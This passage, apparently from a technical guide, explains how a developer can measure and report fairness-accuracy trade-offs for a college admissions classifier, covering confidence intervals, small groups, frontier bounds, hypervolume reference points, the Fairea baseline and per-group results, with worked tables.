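In step 2, the developer has to fix every source of randomness. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* describes runs that gave different results even though all the classifiers had fixed seeds. The thresholding tool had its own random seed, which the researchers had not set.

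The splits in step 2 reuse the same people, so their results are not independent, and dividing the spread by the square root of the number of splits would make the average look more certain than it is. The resampling in step 4 measures the error from having a limited number of applicants, and the developer also has to consider the spread across seeds. Recalculating both scores from each draw keeps the connection between them, since one changed decision can affect both accuracy and the gap. The developer can also apply the selection rule to every draw and count how often each setting is chosen.

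A tie in step 5 means that the data don't separate the settings, which doesn't prove that they are equally good. Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, explain how to show that two methods are practically equal. The developer first chooses the largest difference that would not matter, then checks whether a 90% interval for the actual difference lies entirely within that margin. In their example, two methods differed by less than 0.006 in AUC. With two runs of each, the chance of confirming equality within 0.01 was about 3%. An 80% chance would take 12 runs of each, even if the methods were identical.

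The college may not need that proof. It could decide beforehand to use the more accurate of two tied settings, or the one with less mixup. The choice still affects individuals, because models with similar scores can make different decisions. Ganesh and colleagues found that 17% of predictions on the Adult dataset varied among ordinarily trained models of similar accuracy.

If the college switches settings because of the test result in step 6, the test data have become part of the search. The college would then need new data for an unbiased final measurement.

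### When a group is too small

Some groups are too small for any measured gap to be statistically significant. Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) calculated in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* that if a classifier rejects 90% of people overall, rejecting every member of a group is significant evidence of a disadvantage at the 5% level only if the group has at least 35 members. If the classifier rejects half of people overall, it must reject at least nine members of a group of ten for the disadvantage to be significant.

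They use the large-sample interval only if the group and everyone else each have at least 30 positive and 30 negative decisions. For smaller counts, they use a Bayesian method that starts by treating all combinations of group and decision rates as equally plausible. It then updates these plausibilities with the observed counts and draws many possible values of the gap. The middle 95% of these values form the interval. This interval is more reliable for a small group, but it still rests on little data.

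The college should report such a result as undecided, not as evidence of fairness, and include the interval. It should also keep the group in the results. Combining several years of applicants could help if the course and admissions process have stayed the same. Until the result is clearer, the college can choose between settings based on accuracy and the larger groups' results, have staff review decisions about the small group, and set a date to check again.

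Sometimes a group looks small only because few records state who belongs to it. In one experiment, Taufiq and colleagues had 50 records with known group membership and 2,500 without. Predicting the missing values with a model that was less than 90% accurate gave misleading intervals. They therefore used the 50 known records to estimate the error in the predictions, and widened the intervals to allow for it.

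### Confidence intervals for the best available trade-off

A college that has chosen a model may also want to know whether a better one was possible. Taufiq and colleagues calculate an interval for the true frontier, the smallest gap a given type of model can reach at each accuracy. They take models from their adjustable network, described earlier, and measure them on calibration data they did not use for training.

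Suppose one of these models matches Q's scores on 400 new applicants, with an accuracy of 0.875 and a gap of 0.30. Allowing a 2.5% chance of error for each score, its true accuracy is at least 0.843 and its true gap is at most 0.39. We can therefore be 95% confident that a gap of 0.39 or less is achievable at an accuracy of 0.843. This upper bound holds however badly the network was trained, because the model is an example of one that achieves it.

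The lower bound is harder to find, because a better model may exist that nobody has trained. By the same calculation, the model's true accuracy is at most 0.907 and its true gap is at least 0.21. The smallest possible gap at an accuracy of 0.907 is therefore at least 0.21 minus the model's distance from the best. That distance is unknown, so the researchers estimate it by training a few separate models, usually two, and taking the largest amount by which any of them beats the network. If that amount is 0.03, the lower bound is 0.18.

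The upper bound allows for sampling error in both scores. The lower bound also allows for imperfect training, but only to the extent that it shows up in the extra models. Each bound applies to one accuracy level at a time, so a developer who checks many levels should expect some of the bounds to be wrong.

To judge another model, the developer compares its fairness gap with the interval at its accuracy. A gap above the interval suggests that a fairer model of the same accuracy exists. A gap within it could be due to sampling error, and a gap below it suggests that the network was not trained well enough. Because the judged model's scores are also uncertain, a more cautious developer uses its highest plausible accuracy and smallest plausible gap, and calls the model suboptimal only if it still lies above the interval.

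In one demonstration, the researchers tested the same network on two random parts of 2,000 COMPAS records. One trade-off curve looked worse than the other at accuracies from 0.62 to 0.66, but both stayed within the intervals. Results from a network they had deliberately stopped training early lay above those intervals.

They also judged existing fairness methods on four datasets with three fairness measures. The table shows the average share of models found suboptimal with each test.

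| Method | Using measured scores | Using the most favourable plausible scores |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 45% | 20% |
| Post-processing | 35% | 23% |
| Reductions (repeated training with changing error costs) | 21% | 18% |
| Separate networks with the same type of penalty | 2% | 2% |

Taufiq and colleagues describe the two sets of results as similar, but the share for adversarial training fell by more than half. A developer should therefore use the cautious test before rejecting a model.

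The lower bound depends heavily on the extra models. For equalized odds on Adult, 54% of the separately trained networks fell below it before an adjustment based on two extra models, and none did afterward. For equalized odds on COMPAS, 80% of the separate networks in one table are below the bound even after the adjustment. That figure may be a misprint, because it conflicts with the paper's statement that the main network did better than the separate ones.

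On artificial data with a known best trade-off, all four ways of calculating the intervals contained the true curve. This is encouraging, but one example isn't enough to show whether 95% intervals contain the true curve 95% of the time.

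## Reporting the frontier and the chosen model

If the college publishes only the accuracy and gap of the model it chose, readers can't tell what else was available or what the college gave up. A useful report contains:

1. A plot of every setting tried, with the frontier marked.
2. A table of the best accuracy at several fixed gaps, and of the smallest gap at several fixed accuracies.
3. The scores of an ordinary model, trained without any attempt at fairness, and of a constant model.
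4. The selection rule, with its limits or weights, its tie-breaker and the date when the college set it.
5. The chosen setting, with its test results and error bars.
6. Each group's size, admission rate and error rates.

*FairPOT* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) plots a frontier in much this way. Its method moves the highest risk scores in one group closer to the other group's scores. Liu, Shen and colleagues tried 11 values for the share of scores to move, from 0 to 1, removed the dominated results, and marked the unadjusted model on the same chart. This shows that the curve of a competing method, xOrder, doesn't always pass through the unadjusted model, and where it doesn't, no value of xOrder's setting leaves the model unadjusted. In a variant of the test that used only the highest scores, some of xOrder's models had larger gaps than the unadjusted one.

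Removing dominated results makes a chart easier to read, but it hides how often a method produces a bad model. The college can keep those points and draw them in a paler colour. It should also draw the frontier as steps, because a straight line from medium to strong suggests that every model along it is available. The college could reach those points only by choosing at random between the two settings for each applicant.

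The tie-breaker can affect the results. In *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, Tomar (2025) simulated audits that recommend one of five training methods. When the audit hid everyone's race and sex from the methods, three of them produced identical models, and the tie was broken alphabetically. The recommendation differed from that of a fully labelled audit in 60.2% of cases, but in 43.7% once Tomar counted identical models as one.

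Rerunning the fully labelled audit with another seed, and so a different sample of records, changed the recommendation in 53.8% of pairs. A report should therefore include how often the selection rule gives the same setting when the developer repeats the search.

### A specimen for the college

Suppose the college also trains an ordinary model without mixup, which has an accuracy of 0.88 and a gap of 0.42. Its report could begin like this:

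| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Data | 400 validation applicants and 400 test applicants, half from each group |
| Measures | Accuracy; ΔDP, the absolute difference in admission rates |
| Settings | No mixup, and mixup with a = 0.3 (weak), 3 (medium) and 30 (strong); five training runs each, with scores averaged |
| Restriction | The model may not use group membership, so the college did not consider group thresholds |
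| Rule, set before training | Smallest gap with an accuracy of at least 0.80, the lowest the college can afford; if tied, the more accurate setting |
| Choice | Medium: accuracy 0.80 (95% interval 0.76 to 0.84), gap 0.26 (0.17 to 0.35) |
| Spread between runs | Accuracy 0.78 to 0.82, gap 0.22 to 0.30 |
| Test of the first run | Accuracy 0.79 (0.75 to 0.83), gap 0.28 (0.19 to 0.37) |

The test accuracy is slightly below the floor. The difference is well within sampling error, but the college should still point it out.

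The next table gives the validation results for every setting. Group 1 has 110 applicants who would pass, and group 2 has 30. The numbers in brackets show how many of these applicants are admitted from each group.

| Model | A | ΔDP | Group 1 admitted | Group 2 admitted | Accuracy, group 1 | Accuracy, group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.88 | 0.42 | 112 (97) | 28 (19) | 0.86 | 0.90 |
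| Weak | 0.90 | 0.40 | 110 (99) | 30 (21) | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Medium | 0.80 | 0.26 | 100 (84) | 48 (20) | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Strong | 0.70 | 0.10 | 80 (60) | 60 (20) | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Reject everyone | 0.65 | 0 | 0 (0) | 0 (0) | 0.45 | 0.85 |

Few readers will start with a limit that matches one of these models exactly. A table at fixed levels answers the questions they are more likely to ask:

| Gap of at most | Best accuracy | Accuracy of at least | Smallest gap |
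|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.65 (reject everyone) | 0.70 | 0.10 (strong) |
| 0.10 | 0.70 (strong) | 0.75 | 0.26 (medium) |
| 0.20 | 0.70 (strong) | 0.80 | 0.26 (medium) |
| 0.30 | 0.80 (medium) | 0.85 | 0.40 (weak) |
| 0.40 | 0.90 (weak) | 0.90 | 0.40 (weak) |

Entries repeat because the college has no model with a gap between 0.10 and 0.26, so relaxing the limit from 0.10 to 0.20 does not improve the best accuracy. The college should choose the limits before training, since a small change can make a method look much better or worse. For example, raising the limit from 0.25 to 0.26 raises the best accuracy from 0.70 to 0.80.

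### Hypervolume

Papers that compare several methods often reduce each frontier to one number, its hypervolume. With two goals, each model on the frontier defines a rectangle, with the model's scores at one corner and a reference point at the opposite corner. The reference point is a pair of poor scores that the researcher chooses. The hypervolume is the total area the rectangles cover, counting any overlap once.

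Take a reference point of A = 0.5 and F = 0.5, and the weak, medium and strong settings. Up to an accuracy of 0.70, the strong setting's F of 0.90 forms the upper edge. Medium forms it from 0.70 to 0.80, and weak from 0.80 to 0.90:

0.20 × 0.40 + 0.10 × 0.24 + 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.114

Suppose a rival method produces a single model with A = 0.96 and F = 0.70. It covers an area of 0.46 × 0.20 = 0.092, so the three settings appear better.

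Moving the reference point to A = 0.5 and F = 0 reverses the order:

three settings: 0.20 × 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.74 + 0.10 × 0.60 = 0.314

rival: 0.46 × 0.70 = 0.322

(The rival is for arithmetic only. With the college's base rates, a gap of 0.30 limits accuracy to 0.95. But the order also reverses for a model at 0.95, which covers 0.090 and then 0.315.)

The models are the same, but lowering the reference point by 0.5 on the fairness axis adds a strip of that height under each frontier. The strip's width is the difference between the most accurate model's accuracy and the reference accuracy, which is 0.40 for the three settings and 0.46 for the rival. Worsening the reference score for either fairness or accuracy therefore favors the other, which is the opposite of what many people would expect.

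Models that nobody would use also affect the comparison. If both sides add the model that rejects everyone, the three settings cover 0.129 and the rival covers 0.137, so the order reverses even with the original reference point.

If one frontier beats another everywhere, it has the larger hypervolume, as long as the reference point is worse than every model on both goals. People most want a single number when the frontiers cross, but hypervolume doesn't reliably rank them then.

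### Reference points in three papers

*Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation* (Saini, Hernandez and colleagues, 2025) sets the hypervolume reference point at the worst possible scores, an error of 1 and a fairness gap of 1. It compares three ways of weighting training examples: equal weights, weights from a formula, and weights from an evolutionary search. The comparison covers 11 datasets, with 20 runs per method and 1,000 model evaluations per run. For accuracy and demographic parity, the evolved weights had a significantly larger hypervolume than both alternatives on ten datasets. When a measure based on false negatives replaced demographic parity, that was true on only two.

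Saini and colleagues' reference point, in the college's terms, is A = 0 and F = 0. Measured from that point, the model that rejects everyone covers an area of 0.65 × 1 = 0.65, while a perfect classifier covers 1 × 0.60 = 0.60. The evolutionary search could set weights as low as zero, so it could produce models that give nearly everyone the same answer. The hypervolumes don't show how much of the advantage came from such models. Saini and colleagues also built each frontier from test scores after trying many models, and their smallest dataset has only 303 people, so some points on the frontiers are probably there by luck.

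Du and colleagues moved the reference point to (2, 1) to favour fairness, because they considered the fairness loss harder to reduce than the classification loss. Papers should label the coordinates, because this point favours fairness if the 2 is the classification loss but accuracy if it is the fairness loss.

Their hypervolumes also favor their method much more than their accuracy figures do. In the task of predicting occupations from biographies, their method has a hypervolume of 0.54, compared with 0.29 for training on a weighted sum. Yet one of the weighted-sum models dominates four of their method's six models. The hypervolume's reference point is in units of training loss, and a lower loss does not always mean better decisions. The accuracies and gaps matter more to a college that has to make decisions.

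Sakata and Fukuchi set the reference point from the results. They rescale both scores so that the non-dominated models from all the methods and runs range from 0 to 1. If N is the largest number of such models from any one run, the reference point is

accuracy = −1/(N − 1), gap = 1 + 1/(N − 1)

With ten models, the reference point lies 0.11 beyond the worst corner. Setting the scale from the methods being compared avoids an arbitrary choice of units, but adding another method can change the scale and therefore every method's hypervolume.

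They also report an inverted hypervolume, where smaller is better, measured from just beyond the best corner to the models dominated by others from the same run. The table compares three of their methods. FairBiNN trains some layers of a network for accuracy and others for fairness.

| Dataset and measure | FairBiNN | Group thresholds | Sakata and Fukuchi's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| UTKFace, hypervolume | 0.888 | 0.820 | 0.858 |
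| UTKFace, inverted | 0.258 | 0.156 | 0.101 |
| COMPAS, hypervolume | 0.841 | 0.760 | 0.816 |
| COMPAS, inverted | 0.216 | 0.172 | 0.140 |

Of the three methods, FairBiNN has the best ordinary hypervolume on both datasets but the worst inverted hypervolume. If a developer tests every model and discards the bad ones, FairBiNN's poor settings only waste computing time. They matter more if somebody will adjust the trade-off after deployment without testing each new setting.

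The choice of reference point does not always change the hypervolume ranking. Sakata and Fukuchi recalculated their results with the reference point at 30 different distances, and the ranking stayed the same on two datasets and changed only slightly on the other two. This check requires no extra training and should accompany any published hypervolume.

Even a stable hypervolume doesn't show where on the frontier a method does well. If the college allows a gap of 0.30, the rival's accuracy of 0.96 is far better than the medium setting's 0.80, but none of the rival's models qualifies if the college allows only 0.26. The college can leave hypervolume out of its report, because the plot and the fixed-level table contain more information.

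### The Fairea baseline

Randomly overriding a model's decisions filled the dent in the college's trade-off curve earlier, and it also gives a baseline for judging fairness methods. Hort and colleagues introduced this baseline in 2021 as Fairea. It replaces a random share of an ordinary model's predictions with one constant answer, raising the share in steps from none to all. The researcher measures accuracy and the gap at each step, averages over repeated random draws, and joins the points into a line.

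For the college, the constant answer is rejection. If it replaces a share s of the ordinary model's decisions, on average

accuracy = (1 − s) × 0.88 + s × 0.65

gap = (1 − s) × 0.42

Replacing 38% of decisions narrows the gap to 0.26 and leaves an accuracy of 0.792. Replacing 76% narrows it to 0.10 and leaves 0.705. Fairea then sorts each result into one of five categories:

| Compared with the ordinary model | Category | College's setting |
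|---|---|---|
| More accurate, smaller gap | Win-win | Weak |
| Less accurate, smaller gap, above the line | Good trade-off | Medium |
| Less accurate, smaller gap, below the line | Poor trade-off | Strong |
| More accurate, larger gap | Inverted trade-off | None |
| Less accurate, larger gap | Lose-lose | None |

The medium setting barely counts as a good trade-off, because its lead over the baseline is 0.008, or about three decisions in 400. The category also depends on the starting model. If the college starts from the weak setting, as in the earlier example, medium falls below the line and becomes a poor trade-off. The baseline should therefore start from the most accurate model available, because a badly tuned one will make the other settings look good.

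Fairea is an easy baseline to beat, and some newer studies use harder ones. The group-threshold curve that Cruz and Hardt used usually loses less accuracy than Fairea's random replacement. *Software Fairness Dilemma* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler threshold baseline. It leaves the privileged group's decisions unchanged and moves the other group's threshold until both groups have the same rate of favourable decisions.

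They compared this baseline with MirrorFair, which combines a model trained on the original data with one trained on an altered copy. On 19 of the 32 tasks, the baseline had a significantly smaller gap in favourable decisions, and on four it had a larger gap. But it was less accurate on 24 tasks and more accurate on none, so MirrorFair's extra complexity had some benefit. Tomar uses ordinary reruns as the baseline, to separate the effect of a method from that of a new seed.

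### Why the report needs results by group

A gap can close because one group does better or because the other does worse. Saini and colleagues illustrate this with six people. At first, a model accepts neither of the two people in group A and three of the four in group B. After reweighting, it still accepts nobody from group A and rejects two of the three it had accepted from group B, one of whom was qualified. The gap in acceptance rates falls from 0.75 to 0.25, and accuracy stays at 0.67. The paper describes both groups as worse off, but its table shows no change for group A.

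The college's table shows another way a gap can close. The medium setting admits 10 fewer people from group 1 and 18 more from group 2 than the weak setting does. However, the number of capable group 2 applicants admitted falls from 21 to 20, so the extra places go to people who would fail the course. Whether this helps group 2 depends on what happens to students who fail, which the gap doesn't measure.

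Chen and colleagues ran a larger study of who gains and who loses from fairness methods. They applied eight methods to 44 tasks, built from five datasets and four types of model, and repeated each experiment 20 times with new random splits. In 32 of the tasks, a single attribute such as sex or race divided people into a privileged and an unprivileged group, which gave 256 combinations of method and task. The privileged group's rate of favourable decisions fell significantly in 52.0% of these combinations and rose in 7.4%. The unprivileged group's rate rose in 64.1% and fell in 3.1%.

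They call this pattern zero-sum, in contrast to earlier studies of images and text in which fairness methods made results worse for every group, or for the best-off group without helping the worst-off. (This is known as levelling down.) But the average rates of favourable decisions show that the methods differ a good deal:

| Method | Privileged group, before and after | Unprivileged group, before and after |
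|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | 48.9%, 44.6% | 34.8%, 38.5% |
| Equalized odds post-processing | 48.9%, 46.5% | 34.8%, 39.2% |
| Adversarial training | 48.9%, 46.2% | 34.8%, 35.4% |

With adversarial training, about four-fifths of the change in the gap came from the privileged group's loss, so "zero-sum" describes that result only loosely. A report that gave only the gap would not distinguish this result from the others.

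Another experiment used MirrorFair's decisions only for the unprivileged group and left everyone else's unchanged. Compared with using MirrorFair for everybody, the privileged group received favourable decisions more often in 19 of the 32 tasks, and accuracy was not significantly different in 28. However, the gap between the groups' rates of favourable decisions was larger in 16 tasks and smaller in only one. Any rule based on this gap would tend to reject the option, even though it avoids taking favourable decisions away from the privileged group. The option also requires about one more favourable decision per 100 people, which may not be possible for a college with a fixed number of places.

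Results reported separately by sex and by race can still miss harm to people in a particular combination of the two. Tomar looked for this in four census prediction tasks, using 28 training and test splits and five seeds for each. Methods narrowed a race or sex gap by at least one percentage point in 31,154 cases. In 69.9% of these, either the gap between race-by-sex groups widened by at least one point, or accuracy in the worst-served of these groups fell by at least half a point.

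Two ordinary models trained with different seeds show the same pattern in 55.0% of cases, so that figure is less alarming than it looks. The last column below uses balanced accuracy instead.

| Comparison | Cases flagged | Cases flagged, balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary models, different seeds | 55.0% | 50.2% |
| Reweighting | 29.6% | 26.0% |
| Mixup across states and years | 36.2% | 40.5% |
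| Mixup across race or sex groups | 65.4% | 46.8% |
| Equalized odds thresholds | 94.2% | 74.6% |

Tomar concludes that only thresholds are clearly worse than the baseline. Mixup across groups scores higher than the baseline on plain accuracy but not on balanced accuracy, so a college that uses it has a reason to check both measures.

Thresholds lowered accuracy by an average of 13.3 percentage points, both for the whole population and for the worst-served group. This looks like levelling down, with no sign that one group bore most of the loss. Part of the fall is explained by the thresholds maximising balanced accuracy, while the other methods targeted plain accuracy. On balanced accuracy, the losses were 5.7 points overall and 3.2 for the worst-served group.

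Few of these threshold models would have passed an accuracy limit, since only 1.7% of the threshold cases, flagged and unflagged, were within one point of the ordinary model's accuracy. Of those, 61.7% were flagged, with an interval of 53.5% to 70.1% that includes the baseline. An organisation with a strict accuracy floor would therefore avoid most of the harm, unlike one that looked only at the gap.

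Tomar's results are consistent with the zero-sum finding because the two studies measure different things. Admitting people who will fail raises a group's admission rate but lowers the model's accuracy for that group, so a report needs to give both figures for each group.

It also needs to identify any groups left out. Tomar excluded groups with fewer than 25 people in the test data, which on average removed about six of the 18 possible race-by-sex groups. New York City's Local Law 144, which covers automated hiring tools, requires published audits to compare selection rates by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The audits must also give the number of people whose category is unknown. The law's rules let auditors exclude categories that make up less than 2% of the data. The college can leave a small group out of its selection rule if the group's numbers are too small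 to be useful, but it should still list the group, its size and its results where this wouldn't identify anyone.
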